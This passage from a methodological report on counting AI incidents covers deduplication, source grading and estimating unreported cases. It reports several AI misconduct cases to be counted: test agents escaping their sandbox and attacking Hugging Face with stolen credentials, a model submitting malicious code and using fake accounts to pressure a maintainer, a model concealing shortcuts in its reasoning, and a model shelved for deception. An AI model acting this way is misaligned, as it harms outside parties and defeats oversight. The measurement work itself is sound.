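Tests need their own rule, because they often involve actions that would be incidents anywhere else. ExploitGym assigns agents targets to break into, so an agent that breaks into one is doing its task, but an agent that leaves its sandbox has broken a limit of the test. OpenAI stresses that the agents ran without the safeguards it uses in its products, so the break-in at Hugging Face should not be treated as evidence about ordinary ChatGPT use. It should still be counted, because Hugging Face's servers were not part of any test. The counter should include events that break a test's limits or do harm outside it, and label them as test events.

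Counting only incidents in products would have the same weakness as Amnesty's limits on what it counts. The total would fall if a developer moved risky work from its products into internal testing, even if the work were no safer.

The choice of date matters most when discovery is slow. The Australian break-in of June, which OpenAI noticed in August and reported in September, belongs to the second quarter of 2026 if dated by when it happened, and to the third if dated by discovery or disclosure. The best default is the day of the first action that met the threshold, because the later dates depend on how hard the developer looked and how soon it disclosed what it found. For the Hugging Face incident, that is 8 July, when the agents first got onto the internet, or 11 July if the counter requires actual harm. Using the earliest date means that past totals will rise as old incidents come to light,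 and that recent months will look better than they were. The counter should also record the dates of discovery and disclosure, since the gaps between the three dates show how long incidents stay hidden.

### One incident per connected chain

A cautious default is to count each connected chain of actions as one incident and record its size separately. Two actions are connected if the later one used something the earlier one improperly produced, such as a stolen password, a planted file or a message from another agent. Both must also come from the same developer's systems, because otherwise one leaked password could join several companies' agents into a single incident. For deliberate misuse, actions count as one incident if the same people carried them out under a common plan, so the Chinese campaign counts once.

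Under this rule, everything from 8 to 13 July is one incident because the agents shared messages and stolen credentials throughout. The attack of 19 July is part of the same incident because its agents reused what earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI's report can be read as describing two test runs that day, and if one of them reused nothing, it would be a separate incident. A counter who doesn't know whether that happened should count only one incident, because a minimum count must not exceed the true number.

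The rule also separates some events that look alike. In late June, agents took administrator control of the same software store, which stopped working on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, and the agents that got out on 8 July used a different route, so the earlier takeover is a separate incident. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated test used exposed credentials to write files to Hugging Face, and OpenAI has no evidence of a connection with July. The rule therefore separates the May and July events, which a count by victim would merge. OpenAI's account of those three months probably contains three incidents.

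One possible link between them is that the research model trained while agents were already using an earlier message board, and it may have learned the habit there. But if learning in training counted as a link, almost everything a model did afterwards would belong to a single incident.

Failures that share only a cause count as separate incidents. If the same bug makes an AI assistant delete six customers' files on six occasions, those are six incidents. The AI Incident Database might file some of them as "variants", its term for events with the same cause, system and kind of harm as a known incident. Grouping them this way works well for a catalogue of what can go wrong but less well for a count, because outsiders often can't tell whether two failures had the same cause.

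Counting chains rather than agents keeps the total stable as details emerge. The public learned of the break-in in July, but METR's figure of 700 came out on 26 August. A count by agent would have jumped by hundreds that day although nothing new had happened. Counting chains also allows a provisional count when a source gives only a total. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of one evaluation, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest another developer's. A counter who doesn't know which events were connected can safely record two incidents, one for each developer.

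Critics could fairly object that this hides scale, since an attack by 700 agents counts the same as one agent deleting one archive. The problem will probably get worse, because developers are running agents in larger groups. If ten small incidents a year gave way to five huge ones, the count would halve while the damage grew. A company whose agents all misbehaved together would also look better than it should.

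One number can't measure both how often things go wrong and how badly. For Hugging Face, the record would list about 700 attacking agents, five outside services entered, 12 days from first action to last, and the loss of private code and credentials. These details show that the incident was exceptional, which a count of 700 would not show, since 700 unrelated deletions would give the same figure.

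This only partly answers the objection. Outsiders will not know the size of many incidents, and people tend to quote the total and drop the details. Anyone following a trend should therefore look at the number of large incidents as well as the total. For some kinds of harm, the number of victims matters most. If a single gang defrauds 300 families with cloned voices, a consumer agency will want to know how many families were defrauded. Whoever is counting should then publish a separate count of victims, label it as one, and not add it to the number of incidents.

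## Confirming reports of AI incidents and removing duplicates

After defining an AI incident, anyone counting them has to remove false reports and duplicates, since many reports describe the same event. Amnesty and Iran Human Rights face the same problem with reports of hangings. Most reports of AI incidents are public web pages that anyone can open and compare, which makes them easier to check than reports of hangings. But they are harder to confirm independently, because even numerous accounts of an event may all come from one company's logs.

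### Six steps from report to count

The human rights groups' practice could be adapted to AI as follows.

1. Gather reports from incident registers, news outlets, courts, regulators, developers and victims, and keep a copy of each.
2. Trace each report to whoever first knew about the event, and find out how they knew.
3. Grade the evidence from each origin.
4. Match the reports that describe the same event.
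5. Decide whether the event counts, using confirmation and exclusion rules written down beforehand.
6. Log every exclusion with its reason, and note what evidence would reverse it.

Tracing has to come before grading. Otherwise five newspapers that copied one social media post will look like strong evidence.

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe the closest published model, a catalogue of AI agents' failures. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. To find duplicates, they compared identifiers, sources and quotations, vendors and dates, and titles, and a person reviewed every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records.

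Kumar and colleagues included a record only if they could open a supporting page and quote a passage from it that established the event. They kept another 52 leads without such a page in a separate file and excluded them from every statistic, much as Iran Human Rights left out its 553 unconfirmed executions. They also saved each decision to merge reports, so an outsider with the data can check whether two reports describe the same event.

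Only 184 of the 487 records involve real harm and so count as incidents in the sense used here. In 199 records, someone responsibly disclosed a product flaw, and only two of those flaws had hurt anybody by then. The labels also call for caution because one person made or settled all of them, and the second reviewer could see them while checking. The team's employer also sells security products for AI agents, a conflict of interest that the paper acknowledges.

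### How the existing registers work

Someone counting AI incidents would probably start with the big public registers. People sort the reports in the AI Incident Database, while language models sort those in the OECD's monitor. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's records, as *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains, and gathers no reports of its own. Mengesha and colleagues give the 2026 sizes of the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor.

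| Register | Size | Who groups the reports | Main risk for a counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,460 incidents | Human editors | Some records cover several events, or part of another record |
| OECD monitor | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | Language models | Late articles and trend stories become extra incidents |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Uses the AI Incident Database's records | It keeps the editors' grouping | It looks like a second source but isn't one |
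| Agent Incident Registry | 487 records | One human curator | Most records are flaws or demonstrations without harm |

The AI Incident Database had 6,173 reports by May 2026, about four for each incident (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), editors add a later article, lawsuit or fine about a known event to the existing record. If they can't tell whether an event is new, they should keep the report and ask for a review instead of guessing.

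A record needs only one adequate source. That is reasonable for an archive of allegations, but anyone who wants a minimum count has to recheck the evidence behind each record.

The guide also lets editors create one record for a whole campaign and another for a notable event within it. Both can be useful to a reader looking for cases, but adding them together counts the event twice, so anyone calculating a total has to follow the links between related records first.

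The database also depends heavily on a few people. Of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted, 123 named contributors sent in 4,932, an average of 40 each. Most of these contributors submit articles they happen to come across rather than searching systematically. If two or three of the busiest lost interest, the number of recorded incidents could fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

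The OECD's monitor is more automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models then sort these groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. For each new entry, software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and another model checks whether any of them describes the same event.

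The system adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. This is a serious weakness for AI incidents, which often return to the news months later because of a lawsuit or a regulator's report. The OECD also gives two different figures for the monitor's output, about ten entries a day in one place and about 30 in another. At 30 a day, the method would have produced more entries between its start in November 2024 and spring 2026 than the whole register held.

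Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or suicide, or failed to discourage it. They found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and stories that described a general pattern, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The number of entries rose nearly tenfold, but there were too few individual cases to support any conclusion about a trend.

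The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025. Six described individual people, three described safety tests, and three combined many cases. One of the combined entries was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. Software estimated that the 12 entries together covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, almost entirely because of two of the combined entries.

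Mengesha and colleagues argue that because so many cases go unreported, even a register that overcounts may give a reasonable lower bound for most harms. But a company that disputes the count can point to 74 entries that do not each describe a separate person, and readers may then doubt the three that do.

Combining registers introduces further duplicates. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) pools 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and the AIAAIC register without removing events that appear in more than one. This matters little for its purpose of classifying how organisations respond to incidents, but it makes the total unusable as a count. *Whose Risks Count?* merged entries from the same three registers and got 9,001 incidents. The difference of 704 is not the number of duplicates, because the two studies took their data at different times and *Whose Risks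 Count?* also screened out some OECD entries.

MIT's tests of its tracker cover only classification, so they cannot show whether the grouping is right. In those tests, two expert reviewers rated the severity of harm in ten incidents, and their agreement was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A count of only "serious" incidents would need very clear instructions for judging severity, or the result would depend on who applied them.

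### Tracing reports to their origin

Suppose an AI assistant deletes a customer's archive, and the developer finds the deletion in its logs and notifies the customer. A newspaper quotes the notice, and the customer sues and attaches it to the complaint. Later, an outside assessor working at the company reads the log and includes the deletion in a report. The three public documents come from three organisations, but they count as one source because they all rest on the log, and if it names the wrong customer, all three will be wrong.

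The assessor strengthens the evidence if she checks whether anyone could have altered the log, but the evidence still has only one origin. The customer's backup records would be a second origin, because they would show the missing files even if the developer had never kept a log.

Several prominent people can discuss an incident while relying on the same source. The press reports of the Australian break-in and the prime minister's complaint could all be based on OpenAI's review of its own records. The affected agency would become an independent source if it found traces of the break-in on its servers. Reports of the Hugging Face break-in had two separate sources from the start, because Hugging Face found the attack in its own systems before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's agents.

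One article can also have more than one source, as when a journalist interviews a fraud victim and sees the bank's records. Researchers should record each source and how it got its information, rather than count articles. If an article doesn't include this information, it is safest to assume that the article adds no new source.

A whole register can also depend on a few sources. In the Agent Incident Registry, 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted originally came from one security research website. Excluding those 75 raises the share of these records with real harm from 24% to 31%. One researcher's interests clearly influence what the register contains, though nothing suggests that the website is unreliable.

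Sources should be graded for strength as well as checked for independence, because two independent sources can both be weak. Evidence that outsiders can inspect, such as malicious code in a public software project or a regulator's findings from its own inspection, deserves the highest grade. A named person with direct knowledge, or a careful news report based on one, ranks second. An anonymous post with a screenshot ranks last, because anyone can fake a screenshot of a chatbot in a minute. Two such posts should not be enough to confirm an event, even if they are independent.

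Some statements by developers need more confirmation than others. Iran Human Rights accepts the state's word that an execution took place because officials have little reason to invent one. A developer's admission that its own system broke into a company deserves similar trust. But a developer's account of outsiders misusing its model can also be good publicity for the model's capabilities and the security team's alertness. Such an account may still be true, but whoever is counting incidents should treat it as one interested source and look for a victim or an investigator who can confirm it.

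Grades are also provisional. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to revise or remove a record if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, for example by casting doubt on whether a supposed deepfake was one. Anyone counting incidents should do the same and publish the correction, as Iran Human Rights did when it lowered its count of people executed for spying for Israel.

### Matching reports of the same event

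To find duplicates, the counter compares a few standard details from every report. Each can mislead.

| Field | What to compare | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| System | The product and the AI model inside it | One report names the product and another the model |
| Developer | The company that trained the model | Reporters may name only the company that sold the product |
| Date range | The earliest and latest days on which the event could have happened | Some reports give only the date of discovery or publication |
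| Victim | Legal name, trading name, place and size of the loss | Developers often withhold the name |
| Actor | The person, group or AI agents responsible | Each company may invent its own name for a criminal group |
| Method class | The broad type of act, such as file deletion or voice-clone fraud | Common methods fit many unrelated events |

Software that removes duplicates can mistakenly merge reports of two separate incidents. In an invented example, a newspaper reports that an AI scheduling assistant cancelled 140 appointments at a clinic in Lyon on 4 May. Two days later, a patients' group complains that the same assistant cancelled 60 appointments at a clinic in Lyon that week. The reports match on system, developer, city, week and type of failure, so the software merges them and treats the smaller number as an early estimate. But the company that owns the clinic has two branches in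 the city, and the assistant failed separately at each, so two incidents are counted as one.

Two reports of the same incident can also be mistaken for reports of separate incidents. Suppose that in February a small bakery posts online that "the helper in our accounting program" has destroyed its books. In July the bakery's legal owner, a company with a different name, sues the developer of the underlying model over files lost in January. The two reports give different names for the victim and the system, and their dates are months apart. Only someone who reads both to the end would notice that each mentions 18,204 lost invoices and the same failed attempt to restore them.

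Unusual details, such as the number of invoices, are better evidence that two reports describe the same incident than several ordinary details, because thousands of businesses use the same few models and deleting files is a common failure. The person counting incidents should record which detail decided each match so that others can challenge it.

Software can suggest which incidents a report might describe. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) trained models on the AI Incident Database to compare the meaning of reports rather than just their words. Given a report's title and text, the best model put the right incident among its top three suggestions 98.2% of the time. With the title alone, this fell to 77.2%. The figure for a keyword search using titles and text was 58.4%.

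These figures are impressive, but every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database, so the test did not show whether the software could recognise a new one. If editors always accepted the best suggestion, they would never add a new incident. The sensible use is to have the software produce a shortlist and let a person decide, with "none of these" as an option.

Date windows can miss duplicates. *Whose Risks Count?* first joins records that share a link, then looks for similar records dated within 45 days of each other and uses a language model to decide which ones to merge. OpenAI notified the Australian agency 84 days after the June break-in. If one record used the date of the break-in, another used the date of the notice, and they shared no link, the second stage would not compare them. This could happen often, because the study had no known start date for 865 of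 its 1,901 main incidents and used the date in the register instead.

There will always be some pairs of records that nobody can confirm as the same incident or as separate ones. *Whose Risks Count?* instructs its model to keep such records apart because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". That makes sense for a study of many kinds of harm, where losing an unusual case would be worse than keeping a duplicate. A minimum count must not be too high, so it needs to merge these records by default.

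The counter can publish the effect of this choice. If a list has 50 records and four separate pairs might be duplicates, it describes at least 46 incidents and at most 50. Pairs can also overlap. If record A might match B, and B might match C, but A and C are clearly different incidents, the three records describe at least two incidents.

Two existing accounts may concern the same test. According to OpenAI, another developer, which it does not name, accounted for most of the 19 events in one evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. In October the institute described misconduct by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 during a test in July. Unless someone can show that the tests were different, a minimum count should include only one incident for the unnamed developer and Anthropic together.

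### One actor in several developers' reports

Criminals and spies use more than one company's products. When two developers describe the same group, each will present the case as its own discovery, so adding up their reports counts the group twice.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, appeared in two such reports in February 2026. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to train its models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The two documents contain four accusations, but these describe three incidents of misuse if DeepSeek used both American companies' models under one plan, which is plausible.

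OpenAI and Anthropic each logged only what happened on their own systems. Together, their logs make the general accusation against DeepSeek more believable, but neither company's logs can confirm a particular event on the other's systems. A strict rule should require two independent sources for the same action.

Most groups are harder to match because nobody knows who they are. Suppose that in March one developer bans a group it calls "Grey Heron" for writing invoices from a fake shipping company. In May another developer reports that "Cluster 12" cloned the voices of finance managers in Rotterdam. The names, methods and dates differ, but both reports list the same bank account, and according to the second, the group had been active since February. The counter can reasonably treat the invoices and phone calls as parts of one fraud.

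Now suppose that a third developer reports "a business fraud network operating in Europe" with no further details. This could be the same group or another one, so the three reports describe one or two incidents, while counting each report separately would give three. The third developer could settle the question privately by checking its own records for the bank account and publishing only whether there is a match.

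Similar behaviour in two reports is poor evidence that the same actor was behind both. Fraudsters copy each other's scripts, and groups in different countries may buy the same hacking tools. Shared accounts, servers or payment details are much better evidence, though they can mislead if several groups rent them from the same supplier. When only the method matches, whoever is counting should mark the match as doubtful and treat the two reports as one incident in the minimum count.

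### A trial on eight candidates

The following trial is only an illustration. The eight candidates all made news in 2026 and raise different problems, so their verdicts can't be used to estimate how many AI incidents there were. To count for 2026, an event must have caused harm or broken a stated limit, and the first action that did so must have occurred in that year. The strict rule also requires two independent sources for the event, while the looser rule requires one credible source.

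For the July test of Claude Mythos 5, the UK AI Security Institute turned on internet access and turned off cyber safeguards. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project outside the test and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. In its own published assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

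The event easily meets the looser rule but not the strict one, because both accounts are probably based on the records of a single test. The institute later replayed the scenario to study the model's behaviour, and those replays are experiments, not further incidents.

On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. One tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. Atherton and McGregor treat unsafe manoeuvres and traffic obstructions by automated cars as incidents, and these cars clearly went where they were not allowed.

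This candidate passes both rules, assuming the state relied on what its officers saw as well as on Waymo's data. The trial counts the "several" cars as one incident, though they could be several, because they may all have followed the same faulty map or instruction. California's ban and Waymo's nationwide pause on freeway rides are responses to the incident, so they are not counted as incidents themselves.

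Amazon reported in February that a Russian-speaking attacker had used commercial AI services to help break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, devices that protect organisations' networks, between 11 January and 18 February. Using these services for hacking breaks their rules, so the AI's part is clear enough. Amazon is a credible source and investigated the attacker's tools itself, but this trial has no report of the AI use that originated elsewhere, so the campaign counts once under the looser rule but not under the strict one.

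**Mexican government data.** Also in February, the security company Gambit Security said a hacker had used Claude to steal data from Mexican government agencies. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they had banned accounts belonging to the hacker. Together, the three statements are fairly strong evidence of the attack. Because it began in December 2025, it should be counted in that year, and only once, even though two developers responded to it.

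DeepSeek's use of American models is another candidate incident with an uncertain date. OpenAI had already accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025, and no public evidence shows that the activity described in 2026 was a new campaign. Someone counting cautiously would leave it out of the 2026 total and look for a start date.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model learned to discuss its shortcuts less, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This is worrying because people use written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. But the accident was a mistake by Google's staff, it stayed inside training, and Google gives rates rather than individual events, so the trial treats it as a hazard.

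OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters repeated *The Wall Street Journal*'s report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks, so Reuters doesn't count as a second source for those details. More importantly, the reports describe test results only in general terms and don't identify a particular event to count. If OpenAI published a case in which the model left its test environment, that could be a candidate.

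In October the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, fixed two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of OpenAI's and Google's models. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites as a precaution. Attackers soon broke into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, 2026) found no reports of mass attacks by 26 October.

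The AI systems did what the researchers wanted, and the flaws were in PHP. None of these accounts shows that an AI system attacked a real website. If an investigator found that an attacker had used an AI agent to exploit the flaws against a real victim, that attack would be an AI incident, but the discovery of the flaws still would not be.

| Candidate | Strict rule | Looser rule | Reason for the verdict |
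|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 and the software project | 0 | 1 | Two accounts, probably one origin |
| Waymo's cars in the closure | 1 | 1 | State officers and company |
| Attacks on FortiGate firewalls | 0 | 1 | One investigator |
| Theft of Mexican government data | 0 | 0 | Began in 2025 |
| DeepSeek's use of American models | 0 | 0 | No sign of a new campaign in 2026 |
| Google's misapplied penalty | 0 | 0 | Hazard inside training |
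| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | 0 | 0 | No particular event |
| PHP flaws found with AI | 0 | 0 | No AI step known to have caused harm |
| **Total** | **1** | **3** | |

The choice between the rules affects only two of the eight candidates. The other five exclusions depend on what counts as an incident and when it started, so finding more sources for the same facts would not reverse them. The basic facts of these AI cases are mostly public, and the main difficulty is deciding whether they amount to an incident, whereas in Iran it is confirming that an execution took place.

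The strict rule also excludes the Claude Mythos 5 incident, even though the institute that ran the test and the company that built the model agree about what happened, and both probably wish it hadn't. An exception for admissions, like the one Iran Human Rights makes for official announcements, would add this incident and raise the strict total to two. It would not add the firewall attacks, because Amazon was describing someone else's conduct.

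That exception seems worth making, provided it covers only an organisation's own failures. Without it, the strict count would leave out many incidents that developers disclose voluntarily, which are often the best documented. A counter who prefers to keep the rule simple could instead ask the software project's maintainer for the malicious code or the messages from the fake accounts, either of which would supply the missing second source.

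## Estimating the incidents that were never reported

Someone with a minimum count of AI incidents can estimate how many it misses in three ways: by estimating what share of incidents becomes public, comparing two incomplete lists, or checking a random sample of a developer's records. All three can produce a precise-looking number that is badly wrong, often with no visible sign of the error.

### Dividing by the disclosure share

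The simplest method is to divide the number of incidents a developer has disclosed by its disclosure share. If it has disclosed 24 incidents and discloses 20% of all its incidents, the total is 24 ÷ 0.2 = 120. The shares for executions varied so much between countries and years that an estimate needs recent evidence about the same developer and should use a range of shares instead of a single one.

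One source of evidence is incidents that outsiders confirmed without the developer's help. Suppose outsiders find 30 of these in court filings and insurance claims, and the developer had disclosed six of them, or 20%. Because the sample is small, the 95% range for that share runs from about 9.5% to 37%, allowing only for chance. That puts the total number of incidents between about 65 and 250.

The counter should divide only the disclosed incidents by the share. In this example, the minimum count of 48 includes 24 incidents that outsiders found and the developer had not disclosed. Dividing 48 by 0.2 would give 240, twice the right answer of 120.

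The method assumes that the developer disclosed the same share of the incidents nobody found as of these 30. That is doubtful, because a company that expects a lawsuit may announce the incident first. It would then have disclosed less than 20% of the incidents that never reached a court, and the total would be above 120.

Estimating the share of incidents that reach a database by guessing the pass rate at each stage is riskier still, because small differences between guesses compound and few people could say whether 70% or 80% was the better guess. Mengesha and colleagues list six stages that an incident must pass to enter a public database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it, and then the database must pick up the report and judge that it fits the definition. If 80% of incidents passed each stage, the database would include 26%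 of them, and the multiplier would be about four. If 70% passed each stage, it would include 12%, and the multiplier would be between eight and nine.

A share that implies a total below the minimum count must be wrong. Most other errors leave no trace in the result.

### Comparing two incomplete lists

The calculation of 120 incidents can be rearranged as 24 × 30 ÷ 6. This is the simplest form of capture–recapture, which biologists use to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and count the marked fish in a second catch.

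For incidents, let n₁ and n₂ be the lengths of the two lists, m the number of incidents on both, and N the true total. If the second list includes the same share of the first list's incidents as it does of all incidents, then m ÷ n₁ = n₂ ÷ N. Rearranging gives:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

This formula tends to overestimate when the overlap is small, and gives no answer when the overlap is zero. A correction named after the statistician Douglas Chapman adds one to each figure and subtracts one from the result:

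N ≈ (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

With lists of 24 and 30 and an overlap of six, Chapman's version gives about 110 instead of 120. It also gives an estimate when the lists don't overlap, but that estimate can be misleading. Lists of 120 and 80 incidents with none in common would give 9,800, but the lack of overlap shows only that the total is large or that the lists cover different kinds of event.

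Both lists must cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident, and researchers must match their entries correctly. The lists must also be independent, meaning an incident's presence on one doesn't change its chance of being on the other. Careful work can usually satisfy the first three conditions, but independence is much harder to establish.

### Executions in the press and in the court database

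Amnesty International's *China's deadly secret* compares two lists of death penalty cases. Chinese media reported the executions of 931 people between 2014 and 2016, but Amnesty found only 85 of them in a national database of court decisions. It found 701 approved death sentences in that database altogether.

To avoid duplicates, Amnesty searched the database only for documents from the Supreme People's Court, which gives final approval to death sentences. A capital case can also produce a trial judgment and an appeal judgment, so a search of all courts might have counted one prisoner three times.

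Amnesty did not use these figures to estimate a total, so this calculation is only an illustration. The formula gives 931 × 701 ÷ 85, or about 7,680 executions in three years, which is 2,560 a year. Chapman's version gives about 7,610, with a 95% range from roughly 6,200 to 9,000. That range accounts only for chance, not for flaws in the lists.

The estimate is flawed because the 701 decisions date from 2011 to 2016, while the media reports start in 2014. The formula needs the number of decisions from the three years the media reports cover, which is at most 701. If it was 500, the estimate would fall to about 5,480 executions, or 1,830 a year.

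Selective publicity probably has the opposite effect, making the estimate too low. Officials who want attention for a case may both publish the decision and encourage newspapers to cover the execution, so the two sources overlap more than they would by chance. The estimate of 2,560 executions a year is reasonably close to Dui Hua's estimates of 2,400 for 2013 and 2,000 for 2016, but that could be partly luck if the two errors cancelled out.

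### Splitting the lists

Differences between types of case can also distort the total. The court database included 3% of the drug offenders and 11% of the other prisoners in the media reports. Estimating the two groups separately and adding the results raises the total from 7,680 to about 8,630.

The effect could be much larger for AI incidents. Suppose journalists have found 120 incidents, developers have disclosed 80, and 16 are on both lists. These invented figures give an estimated total of 600. Separate estimates for publicised incidents, which a victim or witness described openly at the time, and for quiet ones could add up to about 2,460.

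| Group | First list | Second list | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executions, all | 931 | 701 | 85 | 7,680 |
| Drug offences | 185 | 94 | 6 | 2,900 |
| Other offences | 746 | 607 | 79 | 5,730 |
| AI incidents, all | 120 | 80 | 16 | 600 |
| Publicised | 40 | 20 | 14 | 57 |
| Quiet | 80 | 60 | 2 | 2,400 |

Publicised incidents easily get onto both lists, so they supply 14 of the 16 matches. The combined calculation therefore makes the lists' coverage of quiet incidents look much more complete than it is.

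But the estimate of 2,400 quiet incidents is based on only two matches. A third match would reduce it to 1,600, and one fewer would raise it to 4,800. Applying Chapman's version to each group gives a total of about 1,700. The split is good evidence that the real total is well above 600, but weak evidence of how far above. The same caution applies to the Chinese drug cases, where six matches give an estimate of 2,900 and seven would give about 2,480.

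The counter can also split incidents by size, because large ones are easier to notice. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) used a form of capture–recapture that accounts for the number of deaths in each incident. It estimates that existing records include 62% to 81% of the deaths but only 53% to 72% of the fatal incidents. A register of AI incidents may likewise include most of the damage but miss many small incidents.

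Matching errors matter more here than in a minimum count. If four of the 16 matches between the AI lists are wrong, the estimate should be 800 instead of 600. If the counter has missed four matches, the estimate should be 480. Merging doubtful pairs is the cautious choice for a minimum count. It also lowers an estimate, but an estimate that is too low can mislead people as much as one that is too high. The counter should therefore calculate the total twice, once with the doubtful pairs merged and once with them kept separate.

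*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* measured the effect of poor matching in simulations where the true number was known. In one set, matching records by an exact identifier produced 95% ranges that contained the true number about 95% of the time, as they should. Matching them by what the action did, which sometimes confused two similar actions, reduced this to 40%. Most reports of AI incidents have no shared identifier, so anyone counting them has to use the less reliable method.

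### Lists that depend on each other

Dependence between the lists can make an estimate too low or too high. If a journalist's questions about an incident prompt the developer to disclose it, the incident appears on both lists, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If journalists ignore incidents that developers have already announced, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

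Statisticians measure dependence with an odds ratio, which is 1 when the lists are independent and higher when incidents on one list are more likely than the rest to be on the second. Multiplying the number of missing incidents, estimated assuming independence, by this ratio corrects for dependence. In the invented example, the two lists together contain 184 incidents, so a total of 600 leaves 416 missing. With an odds ratio of 2, 832 would be missing and the total would be 1,016. With a ratio of one half, the total would be 392. The split estimate of about 2,460 corresponds to a ratio of about 5.5.

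An analyst cannot calculate the odds ratio from two lists alone, because the calculation requires the number of incidents on neither list. The analyst has to choose a plausible range for the ratio based on how each list was compiled.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* also tested two dependent logs in an experiment where the true number of actions was known. Each run replayed more than 300 actions while the programs that forwarded the logs crashed together, so both logs tended to lose the same records. Estimates based on the overlap between the logs were too low by 54 actions on average, and their 95% ranges contained the true number in only 10 of 277 usable runs.

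Comparing the logs with the final state of the system worked far better. The final state shows the changes the actions left behind, even when the logging programs crash. The ranges from this comparison contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs, or 269 of 300 if the discarded runs count as failures. This was an easier problem than counting AI incidents, because all the records together missed only 7% of the actions on average.

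In a simulation from the same study, the share of ranges containing the true number fell from 95% to 19% when the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the final state could not show. The ranges barely widened, so someone looking only at the output would have seen nothing wrong.

The big public registers of AI incidents are a poor pair of lists for this purpose. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on substantially overlapping sources, so an incident that no journalist covers will probably be missing from both. *Whose Risks Count?* matched records across these two registers and a third, but its data have the same weakness. It also keeps records separate when a match is doubtful, which would reduce the overlap and raise an estimate.

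A register based on news and a set of insurance claims would make a better pair, because a company can claim for lost files without speaking to a reporter. The two lists would still be somewhat dependent, since a large loss is more likely to lead to both a claim and an article.

A third list allows a partial check. Suppose it contains 50 insurance claims, of which five match the journalists' 120 incidents and four match the developers' 80 disclosures. Pairing the claims with the journalists' list gives an estimated total of 1,200, and pairing them with the disclosures gives 1,000, while the journalists' and developers' lists together gave 600. The gap suggests that journalists and developers influence each other or favour the same kinds of incident. Similar estimates would have been reassuring, but all three lists could still over-represent publicised incidents.

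Comparing lists cannot reveal incidents that had no chance of appearing on any of them. For example, a grandmother who sends money after hearing her grandson's cloned voice may go on believing she spoke to him, and if nobody recognises the fraud, no bank, journalist or developer will list it. The estimate covers only incidents that could have appeared on at least one list, so whoever makes it should define the total as the number of those incidents.

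### The dispute over modern slavery in Britain

The best-known argument about these methods concerns victims of modern slavery. In 2014 the British government published an estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims in 2013, as part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015. Bales, Hesketh and Silverman (2015) explained in *Modern slavery in the UK* how they had reached this estimate from six lists. The lists came from bodies such as the police, local authorities and charities, and together contained 2,744 people.

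Using several lists in this way is called multiple systems estimation. It can allow for some dependence between lists, for example when a charity regularly refers the victims it finds to the police. But the analyst has to decide which pairs of lists depend on each other. Six lists form 15 pairs, and including or leaving out a link for each pair gives 32,768 possible models. Every model also makes an assumption about the people on none of the lists, and this assumption cannot be tested with the data.

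Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* that the method could not reliably estimate the number of victims. Vincent, Bales and colleagues (2020) defended the method in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation*. According to a further response by Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2020), the defenders wrote that nothing reliable had existed for richer countries before. Even if that is true, the lack of an alternative does not make an estimate accurate.

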